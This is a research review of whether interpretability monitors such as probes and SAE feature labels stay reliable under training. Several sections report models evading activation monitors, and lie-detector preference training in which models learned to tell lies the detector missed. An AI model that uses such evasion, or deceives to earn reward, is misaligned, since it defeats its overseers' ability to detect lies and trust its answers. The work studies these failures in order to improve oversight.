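When two models' outputs are only nearly the same, their internal representations may not even be linearly related. Developers often use a *KL penalty*, a training term that keeps a model's outputs close to those of a reference model. It is based on the KL divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ. Nielsen and colleagues proved that the KL divergence between two models can be arbitrarily close to zero while no linear map even roughly relates their internal representations.

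Suppose two models both give "yes" a probability of 99.8%, but one gives "no" 0.15% and "maybe" 0.05%, while the other gives "no" 0.05% and "maybe" 0.15%. The KL divergence between them is only about 0.001, although their probabilities for each unlikely word differ by a factor of three. When models are confident, large internal differences can affect mainly the words they almost never use, and so barely change the KL divergence. *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (2026) therefore measures closeness by the raw scores that a model gives each word before turning them into probabilities.

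The proof shows that such pairs of models exist, but not that training produces them. Nielsen and colleagues found quite different representations in image classifiers with similar accuracy. In their synthetic experiments, though, wider networks tended to have more similar representations.

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares two small networks that draw the same picture of a skull by computing each pixel's color from its position. One came from Picbreeder, an experiment in open-ended evolution of images, and the other from ordinary training on the finished picture. The skull picture shows each network's entire behavior, and each neuron's activity can also be drawn as a picture. These internal pictures are radically different in the two networks. But the networks are tiny and have separate histories, so the comparison doesn't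 show how far further training would change a single language model's activations.

Results about a network's weights can overstate how much its activations can change while its behavior stays the same. In *Flat oceans*, Lanzillotta and Hofmann (2026) looked for changes to the weights of small networks that leave the outputs on a given dataset the same. In one network, they could typically move the weights about 300 times as far in these directions as in generic ones before the output changed noticeably. But in the second layer of their main network, about three quarters or more of this freedom to change the weights came from neurons that are off for some of the inputs. Changing how a neuron responds to those inputs, while it stays off, changes neither the output nor the activation, so feature labels would be unaffected.

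### How many directions real models have

There is some direct evidence that models represent deception along more than one direction. In *Caught in the Act*, Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) had models argue for right and wrong answers to factual questions and trained a probe to tell the two kinds of argument apart. They removed the probe's direction from the activations, trained a new probe on what was left, and repeated this until the probes did no better than chance. This took about 20 rounds in a model with 3 billion parameters and nearly 100 in models with 7 and 14 billion.

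A "deception" label may depend on only one of a hundred directions that distinguish deceptive answers from honest ones. That count alone doesn't show that the label is fragile, because many of the directions may be by-products, such as the style of a weak argument, that play no part in producing the false answer. If the later layers use only two of the directions, the other 98 can't sustain the behavior after those two change.

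Refusal is better understood, because researchers have also steered it. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) computed a separate direction for each of 11 kinds of refusal. The cosine similarity between two directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, and a few pairs were close to unrelated. Steering along any of them still had much the same overall effect, making the model refuse more, including when it shouldn't. Much as in the toy example, a label fitted to one kind of refusal could score low while the model refuses using the direction for another kind.

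Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, use the same algebra as above to make the general case that if $Jn = 0$, steering with $v$ and with $v + n$ has the same effect, to a first approximation. They also derived steering directions for five traits by two methods. For truthfulness in a small Qwen model, the two directions had a cosine similarity of −0.32, yet the outputs scored nearly the same for truthfulness.

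That experiment is less convincing than the algebra. One would expect directions that point partly opposite ways to have partly opposite effects. The experiment compares two steered models with each other, so they would also behave the same if neither direction had much effect. The algebra is also limited because $J$ differs from prompt to prompt, so a change that leaves behavior the same on one prompt may alter it on another.

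*The Hydra Effect* (2023) reported that when researchers remove one attention layer (a layer that moves information between tokens), another layer increases its effect and partly makes up for the loss. This is another sign of spare capacity, and the second layer looks like a backup that could maintain a behavior when training disables the first.

*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) offers a more mundane explanation for at least some of these cases. Suppose one component adds 5 to a word's score and a second responds to the first by subtracting 2, for a total of 3. If the first component is removed, the second stops subtracting, so the total falls to 0 instead of −2. The second component was only offsetting the first and cannot produce the behavior on its own, but the 2-point difference looks like the model repairing damage. On a standard test task, all seven attention heads that fitted the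 paper's rule worked this way.

### Monitors under pressure

Several groups have tried to make monitors miss a concept in practice, and they have often succeeded. Bailey, Serrano and colleagues (2026), in *Obfuscated Activations Bypass LLM Latent-Space Defenses*, cut the share of harmful cases that probes caught from 100% to 0%, while 90% of the attempts to get harmful answers still succeeded. They also found that SAE features labelled as related to SQL, a database query language, could stay off while the model wrote SQL.

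Training can have the same result. Gupta and Jenner found that reinforcement learning (training by reward) can teach models to evade monitors that score each token separately, but monitors that take in the text more as a whole still worked. *Cross-Model In-Context Neurofeedback Reveals (Limited) Activation Control in LLMs* (2026) describes earlier work reporting that the evasion can also extend to monitors not used in training.

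Unmodified models seem to have a weak form of this ability. Researchers have found that when these models get feedback from a monitor, they shift their activations in the right direction, but too little to escape detection. *Cross-Model In-Context Neurofeedback* kept the sentence fixed so that a model could not change its score by writing something else, and found that only three of ten models had a significant effect on their own activations.

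*Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) found that tiny changes to the input can alter which concepts an SAE detects even though the model's activations barely change. A small shift near a feature's cut-off is enough to switch the feature on or off, so SAE labels can change even when the model's representation of the concept hasn't moved.

How much this undermines trust in feature labels depends a little on the version of the work by Bailey and colleagues. The 2024 abstract lists SAEs among the methods that are "all vulnerable". The 2026 abstract leaves SAEs out of its list, describes the results as nuanced, and emphasizes that some probe designs are more robust than others. It doesn't withdraw the SAE result, but "every monitor fails" is not a fair summary of the later version and may not have been a fair summary of the earlier one.

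These results also don't measure how deception labels fail, because most of the concepts tested were topics or harmfulness. Anyone can check whether a text is SQL, which made the experiments clean, but a "deception" label may not have worked even before training. The models were mostly small and open, with 2 to 14 billion parameters. The researchers also set out to make the monitors fail. Ordinary training may never push models toward that, and in some experiments training with a lie detector made models more honest.

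### Why evasion costs more on harder tasks

In the SQL experiment, the model could evade the monitors and still write SQL, but more of its queries were wrong. Bailey and colleagues call this drop in performance an "obfuscation tax". It grew as the monitors covered more layers, and it was somewhat larger for monitors built on SAE features.

SQL may have suffered when harmful answers mostly didn't because a query has to pick the right tables and conditions and return exactly the right rows, while many different answers count as complying with a harmful request. Each requirement limits how the activations can vary. In the toy example, requiring $x_1 + x_2 = 4$ leaves a line of possible activations, including (4, 0) and (0, 4). If another part of the task also requires $x_1 - x_2 = 4$, only (4, 0) is left, and the label is safe. More generally, $r$ independent linear requirements on $d$ entries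 leave $d - r$ dimensions in which the activation can move.

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024) argues that fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, so models trained on more tasks should develop more similar representations. *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks* (2026) tested this idea in an artificial world of 5,075 cities and seven geometric tasks. Different tasks gave the models differently shaped internal maps of the same cities, but models that were each trained on several tasks had similar maps, even if they had no task in common. When the researchers fine-tuned the models on new cities, some tasks prevented those cities from fitting into the existing map. If language models behave like this, a label could stay accurate for what a model has already learned but miss what it learns later.

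Yamins and Nayebi (2026), in *Contravariance Theory*, turned the idea into theorems. Take two networks whose activations match up to a linear map and a constant shift at two neighboring layers. Let $d$ be the number of neurons in the first of these layers, and $m$ the smallest number that any network of that design must put to real use there to do the task. Then the share of individual neurons that have an exact counterpart in the other network is at least

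$$\frac{m}{d}$$

If the task needs 90 neurons and the layer has 100, at least 90% of the layer's neurons match. If the layer has 1,000, the guarantee drops to 9%. The guarantee is therefore strongest for networks that are barely large enough for their task, and a language model is far larger than it needs to be for any one behavior. Even if all the neurons match, they can change places, as in the swap above, so a label attached to a fixed position could still be wrong.

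Activations also may not vary freely, even where changing them wouldn't affect behavior. In *Constraints on neural redundancy*, Hennig, Golub and colleagues (2018) found a real counterpart of the toy example in the brains of three monkeys, which moved a cursor through electrodes in the motor cortex. The researchers had chosen how brain activity moved the cursor. Of the ten main dimensions of that activity, two controlled the cursor and eight had no effect on it. Activity in those eight could have varied freely, but its distribution depended on activity in the two that controlled the cursor. Nothing in the task pushed the monkeys to break this link, though, so the experiment is closer to ordinary drift than to training against a monitor.

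If a model's activations changed to evade a "deception" label, the loss in performance would depend on how much else the model uses the same direction for. Many different activations could produce a false answer to a yes-or-no question, because the task is easy. Probably fewer could keep a false story consistent through weeks of work on a large project, because the model has to keep track of what is true and what it has told people. Nobody has yet measured the performance loss for either kind of lie.

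## Training with a lie detector: when models became honest and when they did not

Most researchers who have made monitors miss a concept did so on purpose. Developers are more likely to put pressure on a monitor by using it to try to make a model honest. Chris Cundy and Adam Gleave of the AI safety research organisation FAR.AI tried this with a lie detector in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*. Depending on the settings, their models either became mostly honest or lied in more than 85% of their answers.

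### How the detector entered training

Companies often train chat models on human preferences between pairs of answers. A person who doesn't notice a lie may prefer it to the truth, and the model then learns to lie. Experts could catch these lies, but having them check every answer would cost too much, so Cundy and Gleave used a lie detector to choose which answers the experts would check.

DolusChat is a dataset of 65,000 simulated conversations. Each one contains facts known to an AI assistant, a question from a user, and two replies, one truthful and one deceptive. In one example, the assistant knows that tomorrow's press will criticise a shop's banner ads, and a junior designer who has just sent in new drafts asks how people will receive them. The truthful reply mentions the coming article, while the deceptive one praises the designs.

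The detector was a probe on the activations of Llama 3.1 8B. Cundy and Gleave trained it on 5% of the pairs, kept another 5% for the final evaluation, and used the remaining 90% to train models. The probe had an AUC of 0.993.

They simulated the human judges with a fixed rule. A lie that the probe missed went to a gullible judge and got a reward of 2. A lie that the probe caught went to an expert and got −1. The truth always got 1. The chance that the lie won the comparison was then

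$$P(\text{lie preferred}) = \frac{e^{R_{\text{lie}}}}{e^{R_{\text{lie}}}+e^{R_{\text{truth}}}}$$

which is 73% for a missed lie and 12% for a caught one.

In the main version of the experiment, a separate network called a reward model learned to predict these preferences, and the language model was then trained to get high scores from it. The probe was not used in this last stage, so it could affect the trained model only through the preference data, as Cundy stressed in *Peril and Potentials of Training with Lie Detectors* (2025).

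### What a lie earns

Let $t$ be the probe's true positive rate. A model that picks its lies blindly earns, on average,

$$-1 \cdot t + 2\,(1-t) = 2 - 3t$$

per lie. The truth earns 1, so it pays better once $t$ is above one third. At a rate of 60%, for example, a blind lie earns only 0.2. Yet at rates below roughly 70%, the models that learned by trial and error lied in over 85% of their answers.

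The explanation is that the models could learn which lies got past the probe. Their training method, GRPO (group relative policy optimization), has the model write several answers to each question, eight in this case, and makes the ones that score above the group's average more likely. The model can therefore learn to repeat the lies that score well, even though lies do badly on average. If a share $q$ of the model's own lies gets past the probe, the average reward for a lie is $3q - 1$, which is higher than the reward for a true answer when $q$ is more than two thirds. One model, trained with a probe that caught 57% of the lies in the dataset, ended up lying in 93% of its answers, and almost all of those answers scored below the probe's threshold.

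A little more arithmetic suggests why this gets so much harder when the probe catches more. Suppose some kind of lie is $L$ times as common among the lies that the probe misses as among those that it catches. The odds that a lie of this kind gets through are $L(1-t)/t$, and it pays better than the truth when these odds are above 2, which means

$$L > \frac{2t}{1-t}$$

$L$ has to be above 3 at a true positive rate of 60%, above 18 at 90%, and above 198 at 99%. A higher true positive rate also leaves fewer undetected lies for the model to learn from. Out of 58,500 training pairs, a probe that catches 60% of the lies misses about 23,400, while one that catches 99% misses about 585.

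Cundy and Gleave favour scarce examples as the explanation but doubt that they explain everything. They tested a more powerful reward model that sorted answers into truths, caught lies and missed lies. When the true positive rate fell from 88% to 70%, the share of missed lies that this reward model recognised rose only from about 35% to 55%, but the share of answers in which the language model lied rose from about 25% to 90%. The two-thirds mark may explain some of that rise, because a small improvement in the reward model can be enough to make one kind of lie score higher than the truth. GRPO then pushes the language model towards that kind of lie on every question where it fits.

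That models became honest at high true positive rates is good evidence that the procedure can work, but weaker evidence that the probe is hard to fool. A reader of *Avoiding AI Deception*, FAR.AI's summary of the work, objected that a detector which flags everything has a true positive rate of 100%. Cundy and Gleave varied the rate by moving the threshold of a single probe, so to catch more than 99% of lies they also had to flag over 10% of truthful answers. If the threshold is low enough, the experts see every answer, and the model should become honest even if the detector cannot tell lies from truthful answers.

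Random spot checks are a useful comparison because a model can't learn which lies they will miss. If experts check a random share $c$ of the answers, a lie earns $2 - 3c$ on average, and lying becomes unprofitable once $c$ exceeds one third. With a true positive rate of 80% and a false positive rate of 1%, the detector method needed expert labels for about 54,600 of 120,000 answers, or 45.5%. Checking the same number of answers at random would also have made lying unprofitable. The detector does better when lies are rare. If only a tenth of the answers are lies, a detector that catches 80% of them needs about 18,000 expert labels. Used at random, those labels would cover only 15% of the answers, too few to make lying unprofitable.

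### Learning from fixed pairs

Cundy and Gleave also trained models with DPO (direct preference optimization), which skips the reward model. It trains on the pairs of answers in the dataset, making the preferred answer more likely and the other less likely. The model generates no answers of its own during training. At realistic true positive rates, these models lied in less than 25% of their answers, and the share grew gradually as the probe got weaker.

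For comparison, a model that simply lied as often as the lie won in the training pairs would lie at a rate of about

$$0.73 - 0.61\,t$$

This gives 23% when the probe catches 82% of lies, and the DPO model lied in 15% of its answers. When the probe catches 60%, it gives 36%, far below what the GRPO models reached. The DPO models seem to have learned roughly how often people prefer lies, while the GRPO models learned which lies people prefer. DPO has just one pair of answers per question, which makes it hard to separate what made a lie pass from everything else in the answer. DPO therefore offers some protection, but it usually produces weaker models than GRPO.

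The KL penalty, which in this experiment pulled the model towards a reference version from an earlier stage of training, could also greatly reduce deception. *Avoiding AI Deception* found that with a probe that caught about 68% of lies, raising the penalty's weight from 0 to 0.5 cut the share of deceptive answers from a peak of 95% to as little as 25%. The penalty had much less effect with a probe that caught about 91% of lies, and for the DPO models it made no significant difference.

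People usually add this penalty to keep a model's language from degrading. Here it also kept the model honest, but only because the reference model, the original Llama, was fairly honest. It deceived in about 22% of its answers, often when the conversation stated that somebody was forcing it to lie. The penalty would preserve a dishonest reference model's habits just as well.

### Changed text or changed activations

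Cundy and Gleave scored each answer by feeding its text to the original model and applying the probe to that model's activations. Neither the original model nor the probe changed during training, so if the new lies scored lower than the old ones, the reason must be in the text. The experiment therefore doesn't show that the deceptive models learned to hide their lies inside their own activations.

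Suppose a probe scores an old lie from the dataset at 0.9 when the original model reads it, and scores a new lie, written by the trained model, at 0.1. The trained model has learned to write a different lie. Now suppose the *trained* model reads the old lie, word for word, and the same probe scores it at 0.1. The text is the same, so the model's encoding of it has changed. Only this second result would be an example of obfuscated activations or drift.

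Training gave the models no reason to change their activations without changing their answers, because the reward depended only on the words of the answer. The detector was deliberately used only to label data. FAR.AI's follow-up, *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2026), explains that this makes a model less likely to learn to obfuscate its activations. Feeding a probe's score directly into the reward removes that protection. The activations could still have drifted for other reasons, as they do in ordinary fine-tuning.

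Training can make a monitor ineffective without reducing its accuracy on the old test set. The probe already missed certain kinds of lies before training, and the model shifted to telling those kinds. Similarly, a "deception" feature could keep an excellent label score but become useless for one model, because that model no longer tells the kind of lie that activates the feature.

However, many answers from the model that lied 93% of the time scored just below the detector's threshold and well above truthful answers. A lower threshold would have caught more of them but also caused more false alarms.

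Cundy and Gleave also applied their probe to the trained models' own activations, for 100 questions per model, but only plotted the scores and drew no conclusion from them. The trained models had written the scored answers themselves, so a low score could come from the new text, the new activations or both.

In the follow-up, Hollinsworth and colleagues trained a fresh probe on the activations of each trained model and counted undetected lies again. For models with 8 and 70 billion parameters, with three training runs each, the results matched those of the original probe within the margin of error at every true positive rate. The trained model's activations could have contained an extra sign of deceit, because the trained model generates the lie while the original model only processes it afterwards. If they did, a simple probe trained on the dataset's lies didn't detect it.

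This comparison doesn't show whether the encoding of lying moved. Each probe was fitted to the model it was then used on, so both would work equally well even if the encoding had moved. A labeled SAE feature is more like a probe that nobody refits. To test whether its label still applies, one would have to run the feature unchanged on the trained model, using lies it detected before training.

### A detector chosen by its labels

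The part of the experiment most relevant to feature labels is in an appendix. Cundy and Gleave used SAEs whose features EleutherAI's pipeline had already labelled. They searched the labels for word stems such as "Deceit" and "Fraud" and kept the 1,598 features whose labels matched. For each feature, they computed the highest, lowest and average activation strength over an answer. They then fitted a simple classifier to these numbers, using the same labelled answers as for the ordinary probe.

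The SAE detector had an AUC of 0.903, against 0.993 for the probe on raw activations, which means it put a lie and a truthful answer in the wrong order about 14 times as often (9.7% of the time, against 0.7%). The probe was still much better with only 300 training examples, although Cundy and Gleave had thought that features preselected for deception might have an advantage when training examples were few.

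To catch 90% of lies, a detector with an AUC of 0.903 would also flag about 29% of truthful answers, assuming that the scores of lies and of truthful answers follow bell curves of the same width. The same assumption gives 1.4% for the probe, close to the roughly 1% that Cundy and Gleave measured, so the 29% estimate is probably not far off.

Some of the loss may come from the SAE itself, but choosing features by their labels also seems to have thrown away useful information. Moustafa and colleagues lost little when they used *all* of an SAE's features in place of the full activations, although the comparison is loose because their model and data were different. Features that help to detect a lie may have labels about tone, hedging or business news, and a search for words about deceit would miss them.

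The AUC of 0.903 also doesn't measure how accurate the labels are. The word list included "Truth", "Witness" and "Alibi" as well as words for lying, and a stem like "Fib" presumably matched a few labels about fibres. The classifier learned its weights from known lies, and someone with only the labels wouldn't have those weights. There was no comparison with 1,598 features chosen at random. Random features might do quite well on this dataset, because the truthful and deceptive replies differ somewhat in style as well as in truth, and the ordinary probe was already relying partly on wording.

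Cundy and Gleave report no model trained against this detector. They compared the two detectors only on existing answers, and all their results on trained models come from the probe on raw activations. The follow-up also used only such probes. Neither study ran the direct test, in which training puts pressure on features that people chose by their labels.

The reward arithmetic gives some idea of what it might show. If the SAE detector and the probe had the same true positive rate, a blind lie would earn the same reward against either, but the two could miss different kinds of lies. If a detector's misses are roughly random, $L$ is close to 1 for every kind of lie and there is little to learn. If no selected feature covers some kind of lie, the detector may miss nearly all lies of that kind, which would make $L$ very large for that kind. Features chosen by keyword seem more likely to have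 such gaps than a probe that can use the whole activation, though nobody has measured this.

### Recommendations, and a test on larger models

In his talk, Cundy called training with a lie detector "potentially a really powerful technique, but it is risky". He and Gleave recommend using a detector in this way only if it catches more than 90% of lies on the relevant kind of text. They also advise training on fixed pairs and keeping the model close to a reference version that is known to be honest. They suggest keeping another monitor out of training to check whether the model has adapted to the detector.

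The evidence comes from one dataset with simulated judges. The probe learned from the same kind of conversation that the models later trained on, which is easier than anything a developer would face. Most of the models were small, and it is unclear whether larger ones would be easier to monitor or better at finding lies the probe misses. Language models trained with the more powerful reward model stayed deceptive up to a higher true positive rate, which hints at the second possibility.

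Hollinsworth and colleagues repeated the experiment with Llama models of 1 to 405 billion parameters and Qwen models of up to 32 billion. With a probe that caught 99% of lies, undetected lies fell from 34% of answers in the smallest Llama model to 14% in the largest. Before the training, however, the smallest models already deceived in around 80% of their answers and the largest in under 20%, so part of the improvement has nothing to do with the probe. They also did only one training run for each setting at 405 billion parameters.

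As the probe got weaker, the share of lies rose less steeply than it had in 2025. Hollinsworth and colleagues adjusted the KL penalty during training to keep every model about equally far from its reference version, and they trained the reward model for half as long. The sudden jump near 70% therefore probably depends on details of the training, and developers shouldn't treat it as a fixed safety limit.

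They also found that the 2025 method of counting lies was too lenient. GPT-4o judged whether answers were deceptive in both studies, but its new instructions were stricter about answers that mislead by leaving things out. For an 8-billion-parameter model trained with a probe that caught 70% of lies, GPT-4o judged 57.5% of answers deceptive under the old instructions and 74% under the new ones. The verdicts differed on 33 answers, and a person who didn't know which instructions had produced which verdict agreed with the new instructions' verdict on 28 of them. The models that seemed honest in the 2025 study may therefore have been somewhat less honest than they appeared. Omission is also a problem for labels. As Anthropic has pointed out, a lie detector scores only what a model asserts, and a model can conceal a great deal without asserting anything false.

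Probes trained on other data did much worse, mainly because of false alarms. At a true positive rate of 90%, a probe trained on DolusChat flagged 0.3% of truthful answers in the 70-billion-parameter Llama model and 1.9% in the largest Qwen model. Hollinsworth and colleagues report that probes trained on the honesty benchmark MASK flagged 3.7% of truthful answers for Llama and between 43% and 67% for Qwen. False alarms also increased when a probe was trained on replies written by other models and then applied to the model's own writing. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, such a probe flagged more than half of the truthful answers when the threshold was low enough to catch nearly all lies.

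False alarms don't necessarily make the trained model less honest. In a cheaper variant of the method, every flagged answer gets a reward of −1 without an expert checking it. Cundy and Gleave saw more lying with this variant when the probe flagged many truthful answers, but the follow-up found no such increase, even when the probe flagged about half of the truthful answers. An SAE detector with a false positive rate of 29% might therefore still be usable in training, though it would be a poor alarm.

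The most worrying result is that the probe missed most of the lies the models told without being instructed to. Hollinsworth and colleagues usually got deceptive replies in the models' own words by instructing them to deceive, but the models sometimes did so without instruction. The researchers compared each deceptive reply with the truthful reply to the same question. For instructed lies, the probe scored the lie higher in 90% to 100% of pairs, depending on the model and the probe's training data. For spontaneous lies, it did so in only 53% to 72% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. At its normal threshold, it caught 9% of the spontaneous lies in the 8-billion-parameter model and 2% in the 70-billion-parameter model.

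The overall AUC barely reflected this. It was 0.94 for the smaller model and 0.98 for the larger one, because only 271 of 2,979 deceptive replies in the smaller model and 122 of 2,928 in the larger were spontaneous. Luikham's probe for spontaneous deception also did little better than guessing, but it had the harder task of using activations from before the answer began.

Hollinsworth and colleagues don't regard this as strong evidence that the probe is broken, because many of the spontaneous lies were very mild. In one case, an AI in charge of shipments has to tell a religious leader how safe the donations have been, after explosives disguised as religious artifacts got through its checks. The truthful and "deceptive" replies both admit this in nearly the same words, but the "deceptive" one leaves out that the company is re-examining its inspection procedures. The probe gave the two replies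 almost identical scores, which seems reasonable. A fair test of spontaneous lying would need lies as serious as the instructed ones.

DolusChat is also limited as a test of any method based on activations, because the conversation always contains the facts that expose the lie. Another language model can find the lie by reading the text, and Hollinsworth and colleagues expect it to do better than a probe. They next want to test probes on lies that the text alone doesn't reveal.

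## Whether refitting a monitor restores its label

When training has made a monitor unreliable, the obvious repair is to refit it on the new model's activations. Hollinsworth and colleagues fitted a fresh probe to each model they had trained with a lie detector, but the original probe still worked about as well as the fresh one, so the experiment couldn't show whether refitting repairs an unreliable monitor. A proper test needs a concept that researchers can check without the monitor, both before and after training. Toxicity nearly meets this requirement, because existing software can score any text for it.

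### Training against a toxicity probe

Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, used a version of Gemma 3 1B without chat training, because the chat version rarely writes anything toxic. They prompted it to respond to toxic comments from online discussions. A text classifier scored each reply, and they counted a score of 0.5 or more as toxic. To build a probe, they averaged the layer 20 activations over each of 500 replies and fitted a simple rule to predict whether the classifier had scored the reply as toxic.

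They trained the model in two ways. One was DPO, which learns from fixed pairs of answers. The original model wrote five replies to each of 10,000 prompts, and DPO trained it to prefer the least toxic reply to the most toxic. The toxicity scores came from the text classifier, one probe or the average of ten probes.

The other way was supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to reproduce given text, here 10,000 toxic comments. Wehner and Fritz added a penalty for activations that look toxic to the probe:

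$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{text}} + \lambda\, p(h)$$

$\mathcal{L}_{\text{text}}$ measures how badly the model predicts the text, $p(h)$ is the probability of toxicity that the probe assigns to the average activation $h$, and $\lambda$ was 1. This penalty puts far more direct pressure on the probe than DPO does, because training can lower the loss by moving the activations away from the probe's direction. DPO uses the probe only to choose the pairs before training.

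Afterwards they measured the AUC of three kinds of probe on the new model: probes fitted to the original model and used in the training, two held-out probes also fitted to the original model, and two probes retrained from scratch on the new model's activations. Before training, 22–23% of replies were toxic.

| Training | Toxic replies | AUC, probes used in training | AUC, held-out probes | AUC, retrained probes |
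|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, text classifier | 11% | – | 0.866 | 0.770 |
| DPO, 1 probe | 14% | 0.977 | 0.938 | 0.926 |
| DPO, 10 probes | 15% | 0.987 | 0.994 | 0.992 |
| Fine-tuning, no penalty | 38% | 0.974 (not used) | 0.957 | 0.958 |
| Fine-tuning, 1 probe | 35% | 0.942 | 0.947 | 0.973 |
| Fine-tuning, 10 probes | 35% | 0.958 | 0.943 | 0.957 |

Wehner and Fritz conclude that retraining a probe recovers high accuracy. The clearest support comes from fine-tuning with one probe, where the AUC rose from 0.942 to 0.973, but that probe had barely been damaged. The damage was worst in DPO with the text classifier, where the retrained probes did worse than the old held-out ones.

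This odd result may be noise. Wehner and Fritz did only one run per setting and measured toxicity on 100 replies. If they computed the AUCs on the same 100 replies, only about 11 of which were toxic, each AUC has a standard error of roughly 0.07 to 0.09. The retrained probes may also have had too few toxic examples to learn from, since 500 replies from the new model would include only about 55, compared with about 115 from the original model.

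The toxicity labels in the final test may instead have become less accurate. In this run, the same text classifier chose the training pairs and labeled the test replies. If the model learned to write toxic replies that the classifier scores too low, the test counts a probe as wrong when it correctly flags one. In the other DPO runs, the classifier only labeled the test replies, which would make the probes look better there. Human ratings of the test replies could settle whether this happened.

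Wehner and Fritz suggest instead that DPO with probes kept toxicity so detectable because the model has to preserve the features that separate preferred from rejected replies. But in every DPO run the loss depends only on the text of the pairs, so the model has no direct access to the probe's scores.

Using ten probes made little practical difference. It raised the held-out AUC from 0.938 to 0.994 in DPO but not in fine-tuning, and the replies were about equally toxic either way. The ten probes all detected the same concept at the same layer, but their directions had an average cosine similarity of only 0.25. A retrained probe that works may therefore be measuring something quite different from the old one.

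Sometimes a full refit isn't necessary. Wehner and Fritz believe that fine-tuning mostly lowered all the probe's scores without changing their order. In that case, a lower threshold restores much of the accuracy, and a modest set of labelled replies is enough to find it.

### Old SAEs on fine-tuned models

Most fine-tuning involves no monitor, so one might expect an old SAE to keep working. *SAEs usually transfer between base and chat models*, a 2024 study, found that an SAE for the original (base) model can usually still reconstruct the activations of the chat model made from it, though not for the first version of Gemma 2B. Where the fit was worse, repairing it took little data. For Mistral 7B, 5 million activations on chat text were enough to make the old SAE perform as well as a new one trained on 800 million tokens.

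An SAE can reconstruct a chat model's activations well even when many of the active features differ from the base model's. In *Feature Drift*, Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on six base models with up to 9 billion parameters and applied them to the chat versions. The unexplained variance rose by about 5% when the base model read chats instead of ordinary text, and by only another 2–3% when the SAEs were applied to the chat model's activations. Each SAE always has 100 active features. On the tokens where the two models' activations differed most, about one in seven, the overlap they report implies that between 18 and 67 of those features were the same in both models.

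To find features related to refusal in Gemma 2 2B, Galichin and colleagues ranked features by how much more active they were on harmful requests than on harmless ones. Only 5 features appeared in both the base model's top 64 and the chat model's top 64. Removing a direction that combined the chat model's top features lowered the share of safe responses to harmful requests from 100% to about 10%, while using the base model's features lowered it only to about 70%.

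They conclude that fine-tuning gives old features new uses. A label written from the base model's excerpts would then say nothing about harmful requests, even though the feature's direction hasn't moved and the SAE still reconstructs well. (The two models read differently formatted prompts, which may account for some of the difference.)

The drift can also start very early. Chopra fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B on just 50 examples of calls to software tools. At a late layer, the raw activations from before and after fine-tuning had a similarity of 0.976, while the sparse codes had a similarity of 0.873.

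A refit with a lower reconstruction error does not necessarily give more useful features. In *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), SAEs fitted to fine-tuned models had much lower errors than base-model SAEs but were far worse at recognising AI-written text.

### Comparing features before and after training

*Model diffing* is the study of what fine-tuning changes inside a model. One of its main tools is the *crosscoder*, an SAE that gives each feature one strength but two directions, one per model:

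$$\hat{x}_{\text{base}} = c_{\text{base}} + \sum_i f_i\, d_i^{\text{base}}, \qquad \hat{x}_{\text{chat}} = c_{\text{chat}} + \sum_i f_i\, d_i^{\text{chat}}$$

A feature whose base direction shrinks to zero looks like something that chat training created. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) found 3,176 such features in Gemma 2 2B and showed that most were also present in the base model.

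One cause is the sparsity penalty, which charges for the length of both directions. Take a single feature with strength $f$ whose true base direction has length $a$, and let the crosscoder give it length $b$. Ignoring all other features, the part of the loss that depends on $b$ is

$$f^2(a-b)^2 + \lambda f b$$

The loss is lowest at $b = a - \lambda/(2f)$, or at $b = 0$ if that value is negative. With $f = 1$ and $\lambda = 0.5$, any base direction shorter than 0.25 is set to zero, so a feature that existed before training looks new.

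Minder and colleagues got much better results from a crosscoder that keeps only the strongest features and has no penalty on length. Its features included a chat-specific one that is active when a user states something false. But they acknowledge that a crosscoder cannot distinguish a new feature from an old one that has become active in different situations. Anyone checking whether an old label still fits needs to make that distinction.

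Crosscoders can also miss small changes. A narrow change to the model affects few activations, so ignoring it costs almost nothing in reconstruction error. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, added a term to the loss for the difference between the two models:

$$\Big\|(x_{\text{tuned}} - x_{\text{base}}) - \sum_{i \in S} f_i\,(d_i^{\text{tuned}} - d_i^{\text{base}})\Big\|^2$$

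Here $S$ is a set of features reserved for changes. With this method, the researchers found features that control the trained behavior in all ten model organisms they tested, including one that gives hints about a secret word but won't reveal it. They knew what each organism had been trained to do, which makes the right feature easier to recognise than it would be in an audit.

*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (Du, Tang and colleagues, 2026) avoids the problem of matching features by training one SAE on activations from every stage of training at once, so feature 4974, for example, has the same direction throughout. In a small Qwen model trained on maths problems, only about ten features changed substantially. Most of those that grew stronger concerned layout, such as the start of a new step.

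This suggests, reassuringly, that ordinary training changes little, but a fixed direction doesn't guarantee a fixed meaning. If two directions traded places, as in the swap described earlier, the change would appear in the shared SAE as one concept growing stronger and the other weaker.

### Why a refitted SAE needs new labels

A second SAE would learn different features from the first even if the model had not changed, because SAE training starts from random weights. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) paired the features of SAEs that differed only in this random start. They counted a pair as shared if its cosine similarity was at least 0.7 in both the encoder and the decoder. In Llama 3 8B, with a dictionary of about 131,000 features, only 30% were shared. In the smaller Pythia 160M, 42% were shared. Even across nine SAEs,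 about 35% of the features appeared in only one.

Some features without a partner are still meaningful. One was active on abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations, and its label scored 0.865. Its closest match in the other SAE was a feature for single characters inside longer words. Someone who trained only that other SAE might never have learned that the citation feature existed.

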